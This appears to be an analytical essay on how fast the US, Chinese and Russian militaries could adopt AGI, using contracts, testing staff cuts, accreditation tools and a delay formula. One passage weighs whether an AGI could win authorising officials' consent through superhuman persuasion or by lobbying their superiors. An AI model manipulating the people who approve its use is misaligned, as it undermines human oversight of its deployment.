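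Memorandum 11 turned the quarrel into a general policy. Agencies must make sure that no company can switch off or degrade a system that the forces depend on, or significantly alter it without the government's approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year for operational needs or testing. There is a reasonable military case for this, as no commander wants a supplier to be able to disable a weapon during a battle. Kane and Chaudhry agree that private companies shouldn't decide such questions, but they worry that the Pentagon now favours the suppliers with the fewest limits while it cannot check what any of them deliver.

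The effect on the speed of adoption is uncertain. Companies that accept the terms may get through contracting faster than before, while others may decide that government work is too risky. Vincent (2026) reported in October that seventeen former officials had raised a similar concern, telling the appeals court that its ruling would "threaten all defense contractors". The Pentagon could turn to rival models of similar quality, but a company with the only AGI could delay adoption for as long as its lead lasted.

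### Can a waiver create capacity?

Kane and Chaudhry accept that the rules the Pentagon removed were "long overdue for removal", but they object that a waiver can abolish a step without supplying the people or equipment that the remaining steps need. Besides slow approvals, they list shortages of machine-learning engineers and of contracting officers who know how to buy AI priced by usage. The Pentagon often cannot train AI on data from its own operations because its contracts left the rights with the vendor. It also relies heavily on the suppliers' own test results.

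Officials concede some of this. Stanley told a conference that his biggest fear was now whether the Pentagon's computing power could keep up with demand, rather than the enemy, and DefenseScoop called computing a major bottleneck to spreading AI through the forces. Training is also behind. Memorandum 11 gave agencies until early October to develop and begin an AI curriculum. *Pentagon is developing baseline AI training for personnel* (Graham, 2026) reports that in December the board that oversees training for defence intelligence was still working on "very basic" requirements.

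The Pentagon has reduced its testing capacity. Hegseth's memorandum of May 2025 left the operational testing office with 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior executive, and ended its contractor support. This cut the office's government staff from 94 to 46, or by 51 percent, which agrees with Kane and Chaudhry's "roughly in half". Steckler's figure of nearly three-quarters makes sense if it includes contractors. With about 80 contractors, the office would have shrunk from 174 people to 46, a fall of 74 percent. The larger figure is probably the better guide to how much work the office can still do.

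Hegseth gave the office seven days to carry out the cut. Kane and Chaudhry report that it has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list and has not adapted its methods to models that change every few months. A smaller unit for responsible AI has taken on part of the office's work. It began writing clearer test procedures in spring 2026, then lost staff to a buyout scheme and an order to return to in-person work.

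The strategy's defenders reply that delay also harms people, though its victims are harder to count. "The way we've always done it is the most risky course of action," Stanley said. Michael argues for having several models because the leading one changes every month, perhaps every week, so a force that waits for a perfect test will always be using something obsolete. Supporters also expect people to learn by using the tools. One official told Vincent that staff must run each piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in, so that they practise. Besides waivers, Hegseth ordered special hiring and pay, investment in computing, and catalogues of the Pentagon's data within 30 days.

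Learning by use is a good argument for GenAI.mil, because someone who asks for a travel form or a draft report can see when the answer is wrong, and a mistake usually does little harm. The argument is weak for targeting, where the analyst may never find out what was in the building. The strategy calls for rapid experiments in which failure speeds up learning, but this only works if somebody records the failures. Kane and Chaudhry write that nobody inside or outside the programme can say how many of Maven's identifications during the war were correct. If they are right, the Pentagon cannot tell whether Maven's accuracy improved over the 38 days of heaviest use in its history.

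They propose treating capacity as another pace-setting project, with a single leader, a budget and two years to produce results, measured in engineers hired and computing power delivered. They would also allow frequently updated models to be used under provisional security approvals, which the Pentagon could grant itself. Independent testing centres would need money from Congress and staff whom AI companies also want to hire. Much of the work is intellectual, so AGI could be expected to relieve a shortage of such people.

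## Letting AI do the adoption work

Many of the Pentagon's staff shortages are in skilled desk jobs, and a state with AGI could fill such jobs with as many AI workers as its data centres could run. Some AI-risk researchers therefore expect AGI to carry out its own adoption, so that most of the delay would disappear even if nobody suspended a law or set up a special office.

### An employee instead of a tool

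Steven Byrnes's comparison of AGI with a skilled immigrant assumes that AGI could study the organisation, whereas people had to study earlier technologies. If the comparison is right, AGI would take about as long to settle in as a good recruit does, which is months at most.

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, quotes Byrnes with approval in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) and goes further, expecting AGI to be much easier for companies to integrate than a human employee. It could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes and pick up whatever the company's other AI workers had already learned. Hiring people is also risky because employers can't easily tell good applicants from bad ones, whereas a firm that had tested one copy of an AGI could start another. Companies hire people despite this risk, so Patel sees no reason they would hesitate to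 use AGI.

An army might gain even more from this than a company would. Its officers usually change posts every two or three years, and each successor has to learn the job. An AGI could stay in the post and keep what it had learned.

AGI need not join an existing way of working at all. In an essay quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025), Patel argues that people think too much about how clever each AI will be and too little about the fact that AIs can be copied and merged. He imagines a company in which all the workers and managers are AIs. It would have no old habits to change. The military equivalent would be a headquarters that handed all of its targeting to AI and a few supervisors. If 20 people using Maven can match a staff of 2,000, as CSET found, the headquarters would not need to retrain the other 1,980.

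Some steps would still need a person's agreement, which an AI might win through persuasion. Scott Alexander, in the Astral Codex Ten post on AI 2027, treats persuasion as an ordinary skill that a superintelligence could learn better than any human. He reasons that the most charismatic people are rare in the same way as the fastest runners, and that it would be a strange coincidence if the best human so far had reached the limit of what is possible. He and his colleagues predict superhuman persuasion only weakly, and he says their scenario would change little without it.

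Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, predict the opposite in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). They don't expect AI to do much better than trained people at persuading someone to act against their own interests. An AGI would face a similar task with an authorising official, who would take the blame for a security breach. Even a good argument may not be enough, as when the Bureau of Ordnance rejected Admiral Lockwood's measurements. An AGI might do better to find and repair the security faults, so that signing became less risky, or to persuade the official's superior to share the blame.

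Patel is less optimistic about existing models than about AGI. He says that the models of December 2025 couldn't do most jobs, and he dismisses as "cope" the claim that AI has had little economic effect because technologies spread slowly. In his view, the models' main shortcoming was that they couldn't learn on the job. He gives the example of a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a certain kind of cell. An AI researcher told her that it would be easy to train a model to do this, but she has many such small tasks, and they change from day to day and from one laboratory to another. Patel expected AI to need another five to ten years to learn from experience as well as people do.

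Since AGI would have this ability by definition, the whole argument cannot be tested on today's systems. They can still show which parts of the adoption work AI already speeds up and what delays the rest.

### Requirements and contracts

Requirements documents and reports to Congress both gather facts from many offices and put them into an official form. Pentagon staff can now draft the reports with AI in a few hours, according to Emil Michael. In *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, Hale (2026) quotes the accompanying advice as "Use GenAI.mil, do the best you can". That may be good enough for a report that few people read, but it is a low standard for a document that fixes what a force will buy for the next twenty years.

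Drafting a requirement is also easier than getting the services to agree on what they need, since each tends to want something different. An AGI could work out the cost and effect of a hundred options overnight, which might settle disagreements about facts, but it would not resolve the dispute over which service gives up money.

The American forces have been experimenting with AI in contracting for some time. *US Army to launch AI pilot project for acquisition workforce* (Albon, 2024) reported that the Army wanted to learn about the pitfalls of AI tools as well as the opportunities. *‘Digital employees’ are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency* (Konkel, 2026) reported that the agency, which buys and delivers much of what the forces use, had nearly 200 AI agents running autonomously by September 2026. The number of agents is weak evidence of how difficult their work is, which could be anything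 from sorting invoices to choosing suppliers.

Companies that bid for contracts will have AI too. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that in highly competitive fields such as legal services, higher productivity feeds an arms race among competitors. Something similar could happen in defence contracting. A company that loses a large American contract can protest to GAO, which has up to 100 days to decide. If AI can write a detailed protest with almost no effort from the company, more losing bidders may file one, and the government could lose some of the time it had saved on paperwork.

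### Security papers

The evidence is strongest for the security paperwork needed for an authority to operate. The U.S. Army's *Army Innovators Automate Path to Zero Trust with Artificial Intelligence* describes AI Flow, a tool that uses a system's security test results to assess how far it meets the "zero trust" standard. Under that standard, a network keeps checking users and devices even after they are inside. In a pilot on the Army's food management system, AI Flow took about five minutes to complete a review that takes a human expert a week.

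If a week means 40 working hours, that is 480 times as fast. But the Army found the AI to be 89 percent accurate. If this means that about one judgement in nine was wrong, somebody has to find the errors. If an expert needed a full day to check the results, the whole process would be only about five times as fast. That would still save a lot of time. AGI should make fewer errors, but an official would want proof of that before dropping the check.

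On 23 October 2026 the Army opened a more ambitious program, Project Gatekeeper, to speed up security accreditation for companies that want to sell it software. *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the most advanced AI models would soon take part in the project's security testing. A month later the Army said it planned to work with OpenAI on the project (Harper, 2026, *Army plans to work with OpenAI on Project Gatekeeper*). OpenAI also supplies the Pentagon with AI, so the Army will need to ensure that the company cannot influence the approval of its own products. The project is too new to show whether it speeds up approvals.

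Preparing documents faster helps only if reviewers can keep up. Jamie Porchia, an Air Force contracting officer who teaches at the Naval Postgraduate School, studied the approval process in *Unpacking the Authority to Operate (ATO) Process*. Interviewees described holds of one to three weeks each as eleven documents moved through the system. Reviewers often rejected a document or sent it on because they had no automatic way to confirm a detail. Final approval should then take only one to five days, but a surge in applications had left the Air Force with a backlog. AI could remove many of the holds by checking the details. It could also make the backlog worse, because more people will apply if preparing an application takes no effort.

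Operation Stormbreaker, a Marine Corps team that relies on automation, has shown that the final decision can be quick. Executive Gov, a website that covers federal technology, reports that an authorising official approves the team's packages within 24 hours. The team belongs to Marine Corps Community Services, which runs shops, gyms and family services. A breach there would be embarrassing but wouldn't misdirect a missile. The 24 hours also cover only the approval, not the work that goes into the package.

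In a study for CSET, Carroll suggests a larger change: AI agents could attack a system continuously, as a hostile hacker would, and so replace much of the paperwork with up-to-date evidence. This would make better use of scarce experts. Carroll also proposes experiments with agents that collect security assessments from other offices, so that nobody has to repeat them. She warns that these agents would bring together scattered information about weaknesses in government systems, making it a valuable target for an enemy. She wants a joint task force from the military, the intelligence agencies and the rest of the government to supervise the agents.

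### Old software, test plans and simulation

An AI planning tool is of little use until it can draw on the systems that record where the ammunition is and which aircraft can fly. Many of these systems are old, and engineers have to write code to connect them. Writing code is one of the things AI does best, and the Pentagon now tells its staff to use AI for this. An instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 describes AI as a way to speed up software development and system integration, according to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026).

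The same instruction requires steps that skill alone cannot speed up. It classes AI-written code as "unverified input", which must pass the same reviews and security tests as code written by hand. A human must approve any AI-generated change to a function that affects safety or security. Developers remain accountable for the result and must record which models and important datasets they used. They may not put non-public code, configuration files or technical drawings into outside AI tools that the Pentagon has not approved.

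These are sensible precautions for software that may help aim weapons. They allow some acceleration, because only critical functions need human approval and another AI could presumably do much of the remaining review. But even if an expert AI finished a connection in an hour, it might be weeks before a person read it.

For now, the Pentagon also sends people to help its units adopt AI. Its GenAI.mil Task Force has placed technical experts in units such as the 82nd Airborne Division to build AI into their daily work, according to *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026). OpenAI does something similar for business customers. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that its engineers work with the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers. A system that could integrate itself would not need this help, so the number of experts each unit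 requires is a useful sign of whether Byrnes's comparison has begun to hold.

AI can draft a test plan, choose the trials likely to reveal the most and analyse the results. But somebody must still run the trials, and a system that does well on paper may still perform poorly in use. Steve Newman gives an example in *Lab vs. Life*, his summary of Narayanan and Kapoor's views in Second Thoughts. A program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, seemed accurate when its makers tested it, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

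A complete simulation can replace real-world trials. Newman contrasts AlphaZero, a program that surpassed every human at chess after three hours of playing against itself, with self-driving cars, which have taken about two decades. Engineers have to keep going back to real streets because a simulated street, unlike the rules of chess, leaves out some of what can happen.

Air combat lies somewhere in between. In August 2020 an AI program beat an experienced F-16 pilot by five fights to none in a simulator, in a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. An AI-controlled jet first flew against a crewed F-16 three years later, in September 2023. Over 21 test flights, engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of safety-critical software. AGI could have written those changes much faster, and a better simulator might have made some of the flights unnecessary, but the engineers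 learned where the simulator was wrong by flying the jet.

### Half an hour of training

Besides drafting manuals, AGI could give every soldier a patient private tutor. A bigger saving may come from weapons that leave less to teach.

Shashank Joshi, defence editor of The Economist, described such a case to ChinaTalk. Ukrainian pilots of first-person-view drones told him that highly trained members of an elite unit could hit their targets 70 to 75 percent of the time. An average pilot managed perhaps 15 to 20 percent, since jamming can cut the signal at any moment. When AI guides the drone over the last few hundred metres, or in some cases the last two kilometres, the hit rate rises above 80 percent. Joshi says operators can achieve this with about 30 minutes of training instead of the usual roughly three months.

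An average pilot would therefore hit at least four times as often after a tiny fraction of the training. Elite pilots gain little, which shows that the AI has mostly replaced a skill that few people had. Joshi's figures are informal, and those for AI guidance concern systems whose makers benefit from impressive numbers. They also cover only the final approach. Half an hour of training does not teach a soldier to choose a target, repair a drone or hide from the enemy. Even so, the shortage of instructors and practice ranges would matter much less if most recruits could skip the hardest part of the course.

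Fewer operators would reduce training further. In the same interview, Horowitz imagines one person overseeing perhaps 50 weapons that steer themselves for the last two kilometres. A force that launched 5,000 drones at once would then need 100 operators instead of 5,000. He adds that such drones may work better if they don't communicate with one another, because an enemy could jam or hack the signals. Without that communication, the drones would also need less of the difficult software that coordinated swarms require.

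This is the best evidence so far that AI can make its own adoption easier. The method doesn't require general intelligence, and it has worked in a real war.

### The speed of people and institutions

Narayanan and Kapoor do not think better AI will remove the barriers to adoption. They divide the spread of a technology into four stages, each with its own speed limit: developers invent a method, companies turn it into products, users learn to work with them, and organisations and laws adapt. Narayanan told O'Reilly, the technology publisher, that the pace of adoption depends on "the rate at which human behavior can change" and on how quickly organisations find new ways of doing business.

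They warn against treating access as adoption. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of its users chose one on any given day. Kelley (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* that GenAI.mil had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026, and the same caution applies to that count.

Narayanan and Kapoor also say that AI usually speeds up parts of a job that were not causing the delay. Earlier software has already made most of the easy savings, and the remaining delays often come from regulation or other outside constraints. The authority to operate is a fairly good example. They add that many limits on an AI system are external, so it could not overcome them by improving its own design. Newman's summary includes another obstacle, that much of what an organisation knows is not written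 down. An AGI could read every file in a headquarters and still not know whose objections people ignore in practice.

The reasoning-model example also supports the other side. Narayanan and Kapoor report that use of these models rose dramatically once OpenAI released GPT-5, which automatically chose when to reason at length. Users had been slow to learn when to make that choice themselves, and OpenAI solved the problem by automating it, which no army could do with the telegraph.

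Newman offers two answers that believers in rapid change might give. AI might adapt itself to the job, whereas earlier technologies forced people to rearrange the job around them. It might also be so useful that bold firms adopt it early, ignore some rules (as Uber did with taxi laws), and drive cautious rivals out of business.

The answer about competition works less well for armies. A new company can take an old one's customers, but nobody can start a second US Army to replace the first. A foreign enemy can provide the competition, though only a war would fully show which side had adopted AI better. The answer about adaptation is stronger. Like a new officer, an AGI could ask people how things really work, and it would have the patience to ask all of them.

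A common reply is that the past may be a poor guide. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes it like earlier technologies. The economist Tyler Cowen is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor. In *Why I think AI take off is relatively slow* he writes that it is as if "some Star Trek technology fell into our backyard", and asks how long people will need to combine it with everything else they do. Electricity arguably took up to forty years. He expects AI to be faster, but doubts that economic models can predict how much faster.

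Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their whole thesis may be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself. According to a commenter in the forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan has also said that he would significantly change his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. That test would be difficult to apply inside the Pentagon, because an assistant could fail for lack of permission rather than ability. One official complained that GenAI.mil couldn't work in their inbox, but it may not have been allowed to.

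### What a cleverer model would not solve

Patel takes slow adoption as evidence that AI models lack skills, while Narayanan and Kapoor take it as evidence that institutions are slow. This is part of the reason the two sides don't address each other's arguments. One way to separate the explanations is to ask whether a smarter model would finish each step of adoption sooner.

The official with the inbox could work twelve times as fast with Claude at home as on government systems. Some of that difference may come from the quality of the models, but much of it probably comes from what the software is allowed to access.

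| Task | What AI does now | What would still delay AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Drafts long official reports in hours | Agreement between the services |
| Contracts | Supports buyers in pilots and as agents | Negotiation, funding, protests |
| Connecting old software | Writes and helps to test code | Access to code and data, human approval of critical changes |
| Security papers | Does a week's review in five minutes, with errors | An official who accepts the risk |
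| Test plans | Drafts plans and analyses results | Trials with real users |
| Simulation | Beat a human pilot in simulated dogfights | Flights that check the simulator |
| Manuals | Drafts and updates text | Agreement on how to fight |
| Courses | Guidance software cuts drone training to about 30 minutes | Practice as a unit |

Most of what is left concerns permission and physical trials. Access to data is a kind of permission, and the comparison between AGI and a new employee depends on it. The AGI Patel describes reads everything on its first morning. An army divides its secrets so that no newcomer can do this, and very few people ever can. A government could make an exception for AGI, but then the theft or failure of that one system could expose everything. Carroll sees the same danger in her agents on a smaller scale.

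*Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) describes a pilot, launched in October 2026, in which AI will help manage classification. According to the memo behind the pilot, outdated procedures cause "dysfunction" that endangers the department's mission. If the pilot works, AI could sort files much faster than people do, including files that have been overclassified for years. Someone would still have to decide which people or AI systems may read them.

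### How much delay would remain

A simple formula gives a sense of how much time AI could save:

**New time = (labour time ÷ speed-up) + physical time + consent time**

Labour time is how long skilled desk work takes, and the speed-up is how many times faster AI does it. Physical time covers trials, construction and practice. Consent time is how long people take to agree or to trust the result. A fourth kind of delay exists only because of a rule, and it falls to zero if somebody waives the rule. The formula covers only the critical path, so it leaves out work that can go on in the background.

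The example starts with an estimate of 24 months to adopt the planning tool. The Pentagon's AI chief says that going from a call for proposals to permission to run the software can take 18 months, and the example adds six months to train the headquarters staff and try the tool in exercises. The example assumes that the money, an approved computing site and engineers with security clearances are already available.

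The estimate for the drone force starts at 60 months. This is the sum of the 21 months LUCAS took from the first idea to combat and the roughly 39 months Ford needed to reach full production at Willow Run. Adding them assumes that mass production begins only after the first drones have been proven in combat.

How each total divides between the four kinds of delay is an illustrative guess, because nobody seems to have measured it.

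| Months on the critical path | Planning tool | Drone force |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that somebody could waive | 4 | 3 |
| Labour | 12 | 15 |
| Physical time | 3 | 34 |
| Consent | 5 | 8 |
| **Total before any shortcut** | **24** | **60** |

The evidence for the speed-up varies widely. AI Flow was 480 times as fast as an expert at one task. *Generative AI Adoption in the US Military* (Stiles and Netessine, 2025) estimated that the generative AI of the time could raise the output of the Pentagon's military and civilian staff by up to 17 percent, a speed-up of 1.17, and expected the rollout to take years. The two figures are compatible because most jobs include many tasks that AI cannot yet do, and the time spent on those tasks limits the total gain. The example uses a speed-up of ten as a cautious figure for AGI.

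With the rules waived, the planning tool would take 12 ÷ 10 + 3 + 5 = 9.2 months, and the drone force would take 15 ÷ 10 + 34 + 8 = 43.5 months. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Planning tool (months) | Drone force (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up of ten, rules waived | 9.2 | 43.5 |
| Speed-up of only 1.17 | 18.3 | 54.8 |
| Speed-up of 480 | 8.0 | 42.0 |
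| Rules stay in force | 13.2 | 46.5 |
| Physical time halved | 7.7 | 26.5 |
| Physical time doubled | 12.2 | 77.5 |
| Consent time halved | 6.7 | 39.5 |
| Consent time doubled | 14.2 | 51.5 |

For the planning tool, raising the speed-up from 1.17 to ten saves nine months, but raising it from ten to 480 saves only about one more, because so little labour is left. After that, the total time depends mainly on how long officials take to consent. A state with AGI would gain more from an official who signs two months earlier than from a model that writes the papers in seconds. For the drones, physical time matters far more than anything else, and the total would still be three and a half years even if the documents were written instantly.

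The estimate for the drones also depends heavily on the starting figure. If the force went through the normal system for major weapons and the proportions stayed the same, GAO's average of 132 months would shrink to about 96 months, or eight years, and the result would be only a first usable capability.

Once AI has shortened some steps, the critical path can also shift to steps that nobody worried about when the whole process took years. Suppose the engineers for the planning tool did need new Top Secret clearances before they could start, adding eight months. That delay would have been a quarter of the old total of 32 months, but it would be almost half of the new total of about 17. A new classified computing site that took 18 months or more to approve would by itself take longer than everything else in the calculation.

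AI-risk researchers could fairly object that the formula holds physical time and consent time constant, whereas they argue that AGI would reduce both. It might design drones that need fewer prototypes and factories that are quicker to build. It might also win people's trust sooner, or replace a headquarters staff instead of training it. If AGI halved both kinds of delay, the planning tool would take about five months and the drone force just under two years. A sceptic could reply that a surge in AI-written applications would double consent time, while the rules stayed in place and the speed-up remained at 1.17. The planning tool would then take 27 months, slightly longer than without AI.

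Better data could narrow this range. Hegseth's January strategy requires the leaders of the seven pace-setting projects to report monthly on how fast they deploy AI and how long each operational cycle takes, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). If those reports also recorded how much of each delay was spent on labour, trials and waiting for a decision, their figures could replace most of the guesses in the first table.

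## Would a more centralised state adopt faster?

A state that takes two years to adopt AGI in its military loses its lead only if a rival adopts it faster. The military lead a state gets from AGI equals its head start in AGI, plus its rival's adoption time, minus its own adoption time. Suppose American firms build AGI six months before Chinese ones. If both armies need two years to adopt it, the United States keeps its six-month lead. If China's army needs only one year, China leads by six months. If China's army needs four years, the United States leads by two and a half years.

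This arithmetic is why Horowitz worries that American companies will lead the world in AI while China gets the military benefit sooner. Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk, suggested in the same interview that the American head start might be very short. The Soviet Union took about three years to catch up with the United States on the hydrogen bomb, but he thinks the Chinese company DeepSeek has shown that a rival can catch up with an AI model in about three months, partly by training on its output. AGI might be harder to copy, but if it isn't, a few months' difference in adoption could decide which army benefits first.

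Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote its first policy on autonomous weapons, told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that the two countries are in an "adoption competition" rather than an arms race. AI accounted for only about 1 percent of the Pentagon's budget. Like Horowitz, Scharre thinks using AI well matters more than being first. He also pointed out that states can count each other's ships and tanks but cannot easily compare algorithms. The two governments may therefore not know which of them is ahead.

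### What China's leaders can order

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), belong to the Communist Party. Xi Jinping leads both the party and the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, so he can reorganise it without persuading an independent legislature. In 2015 he created the Strategic Support Force, which handled space, cyber and electronic warfare, and in 2024 he split it into three new forces. The Pentagon needs a law to create its Autonomous Warfare Command. Xi's method was quicker, but the force he created presumably did not work well, since it lasted only about eight years.

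He also has broad powers over civilian industry. Under the National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010, the state can requisition civilian equipment and buildings, with compensation, once the legislature's standing committee orders mobilisation. If the threat is direct and urgent, the cabinet and the Central Military Commission can start mobilising before that order. China has never used the law in a major war. Even so, a Chinese AI company would find it much harder than Anthropic did to refuse the army's terms and go to court over it.

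China's clearest advantage is its factories. Steckler quotes one drone maker's claim that building drones in the United States is "literally 100 times more expensive", because American rules limit the use of Chinese components in weapons. Many drones on the Pentagon's own approved list still contain Chinese motors, batteries or controllers. Its factories would help China most with a drone force, where production takes the longest. But this advantage comes more from decades of industrial growth than from the party's control of the army, and Ukraine has also used cheap Chinese parts to build millions of drones.

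### Evidence from Chinese contracts

The party has long tried to draw civilian technology into the PLA, a policy it has called military-civil fusion. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, CSET, 2025) draws on 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024, and analyses the 338 organisations that won at least two. Over 70 percent of these were companies that reported no state ownership, and most of those companies were founded after 2010. The companies reporting no state ownership won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned firms or the research institutions.

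One of these companies, Sichuan Tengden, sold the PLA's Rocket Force a combat drone. This is one of the first known cases in which a firm outside the state sector supplied the PLA with a complete weapon. But Tengden still has ties to the state. Its founder came from a state aircraft design institute, and two regional governments invested in it.

State-owned firms still received most of the money. Their contracts averaged about $747,000, compared with $170,000 for the newer companies. McFaul and colleagues add that the state firms remain sheltered from competition, especially for major weapons.

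The 2,090 notices that gave a price add up to only $535.5 million over two years, slightly more than the $480 million ceiling on Palantir's 2024 contract for Maven. This total excludes secret contracts, so it cannot show which army spends more on AI. But the average public contract, at about $256,000, looks more like funding for an experiment than for equipping a whole force.

The PLA's requests to suppliers give a similar impression. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the same two years. Some are for what look like early versions of a planning tool or a drone force. One was for software to help commanders plan responses to "major international and domestic events", and another was for a way to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

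Many requests gave the supplier only three to six months to finish, which is less time than an American software project can wait for its authority to operate. But setting a deadline doesn't guarantee delivery, as the Pentagon found in July 2026, and Probasco and colleagues say they can't tell whether the projects produced anything that worked or that units used. Many requests also required bidders to have operated for at least three years, which shuts out the newest firms, though the PLA makes exceptions. It has asked for models from DeepSeek, which started in 2023.

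China therefore seems able to start many small AI projects quickly. Nobody has published good evidence that it spreads the successful ones through its forces faster than the Pentagon spread Maven.

### Purges, missing data and distrust

Xi's orders still need people to carry them out, and he has removed many of the most senior ones. On 28 August 2026 China dropped Zhang Youxia, the army's second-in-command, and Liu Zhenli, its chief of joint staff, from the Central Military Commission. This left only Xi and one other active member on a commission that used to have seven, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026). In September the party expelled both generals, accusing them of disloyalty, corruption and dereliction of duty, according to The Straits Times' *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption*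 (2026).

The purge extends to leaders of the arms industry. Radio Free Asia's *五中全会公布处分大批军工领导* (2026) reports 34 disciplinary cases at a party meeting in October, 16 of them military, and highlights four leaders of the nuclear, space and other defence industries.

Dismissals can speed up change, as they did for the US Air Force's drones after 2008, and Xi can remove any general who obstructs AI. But the replacements must be capable and willing to make decisions. CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026) reported in August that acting or unconfirmed officers appeared to fill many senior posts. Such an officer has good reason not to approve an untested system from a supplier whom investigators might arrest next year. American officials hesitate to sign off on systems because a security breach could damage their careers, while Chinese officials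 may have to fear prison.

Zhang was also one of the last senior Chinese officers to have fought in a war, against Vietnam. The PLA's lack of recent combat matters for AI because it leaves the army with little data from real battles. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) read 130 articles on military AI that Chinese journals published between 2020 and 2022, and analysed 59 that discussed obstacles. Most authors whose employers he could identify worked for the PLA, the arms industry or universities. Some feared that weapons trained on data from exercises would behave differently in battle, which is larger and more intense.

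Other complaints would be familiar in the Pentagon. Writers from the Dalian Naval Academy said that the forces recorded some data on paper and seldom digitised it, so other units could not use it to train their own systems. Other writers described trouble sharing data between services, or worried about weak standards and testing. A leader with Xi's authority could have ordered the services to share their data years ago, so either nobody gave that order or it was not enough.

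These articles predate the recent boom in large language models, and the writers may not have known about secret projects. Bresnick warns that the writers' fears may not match reality. Most of them thought the United States was ahead in military AI, while American officials worry that China will overtake it. Each side may be comparing its rival's announcements with its own daily frustrations.

The PLA's leaders also distrust their officers' judgement, and Probasco and colleagues think this is one reason the leaders want AI to support decisions. That could make a planning tool quicker to adopt in China than in the United States, where commanders are freer to ignore it. Bresnick, in *China Bets Big on Military AI*, suggests that centralised decision-making may limit how well the PLA can use such tools. Both effects are possible, since a headquarters might install the tool within months but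 gain little from it if junior officers had to wait for permission before acting on its output.

### Russia's attack drone

Russia also has a centralised government and, unlike China, has had years of war to learn from. Ruzic's comparison of Western, Russian and Chinese adoption relies heavily on the Lancet, a Russian attack drone that costs $30,000 to $35,000. Open-source trackers had recorded about 2,800 Lancet strikes by mid-2024. Ruzic writes that when operators find the drone lacks range or explosive power, engineers at its manufacturer, ZALA, respond within weeks, while Western programmes typically take five to ten years from concept to deployment.

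Those two figures aren't directly comparable, because ZALA's engineers were improving a drone that existed before the full-scale invasion, whereas the Western figure covers the development of new systems. The Lancet's 77.7 percent hit rate is a Russian claim. Trackers rely largely on published videos, and armies rarely publish their misses. Ruzic acknowledges that secrecy makes the failure rate hard to verify.

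His point about cost holds even at a much lower hit rate. If only one Lancet in five hit its target, each hit would cost $150,000 to $175,000, still far less than the guns and radars worth millions that Lancets often attack. That makes the Lancet good value, but it doesn't show that central control helped Russia adopt it quickly. Ruzic attributes the speed to operators who deal directly with the manufacturer and skip formal certification. Ukrainian units do much the same under a very different government.

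Ruzic's evidence on China is thinner. He argues that China combines Western technology with Russian speed, but acknowledges that he inferred this from outward signs because Chinese institutions are opaque. One of those signs is a demonstration of unmanned boats near Zhuhai, which the article lists among 2024 exercises but dates to March 2026. Even a flawless demonstration would be weak evidence of what ordinary crews can do.

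### How much time central control could save

Central control reduces rules more than it reduces the other three causes of delay. It also reduces the number of people who can refuse consent. No committee in Beijing could keep an unwanted drone in service for a decade, as Congress has done with the Global Hawk. Labour and physical processes take as long under any government, unless one has more workers, better AI or bigger factories. Soldiers' trust also remains hard to command.

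The earlier estimates for the planning tool and the drone force give a rough idea of how much this could matter. The table shows how many months after American AGI arrives each military would have adopted the system. The figures assume that China gets AGI six months after the United States, that AI makes desk work ten times faster in both countries, and that China waives all its rules.

| Assumption | Planning tool (months) | Drone force (months) |
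|---|---|---|
| United States, rules in force | 13.2 | 46.5 |
| United States, rules waived | 9.2 | 43.5 |
| China, consent time halved | 12.7 | 45.5 |
| China, consent time and factory time halved | 12.7 | 28.5 |
| China, consent time doubled | 20.2 | 57.5 |

If central control halved the time spent on consent, China would have the planning tool about two weeks before the United States if the Pentagon kept its rules, but more than three months after it if the Pentagon waived them. The drone force depends much more on manufacturing. If China's factories halved the physical time, China would finish fifteen months before the United States even if the Pentagon waived every rule. If the purges made officials so cautious that consent took twice as long, China would finish last in both cases. These illustrations are based on guesses, but they suggest that Washington should worry more about China's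 factories than about Xi's power to give orders.

### Who reports that a system is failing?

A military can formally adopt a system that performs badly, and central control may make this harder to discover. Scharre gave Rodriguez the example of VRYAN, an intelligence system the Soviet Union built in the 1980s to estimate the likelihood of a surprise American attack. It drew on signs such as the amount of blood in American blood banks and the whereabouts of senior leaders. The KGB judged its agents by the information they brought in, so they had a reason to keep producing reports, and much of what they supplied was bogus.

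An AGI in the same position could catch some false reports by comparing them with others. This would be harder if every unit exaggerated in the same direction, because the reports would then agree. The AGI would need independent evidence, such as trials run by people with nothing to gain from a good result.

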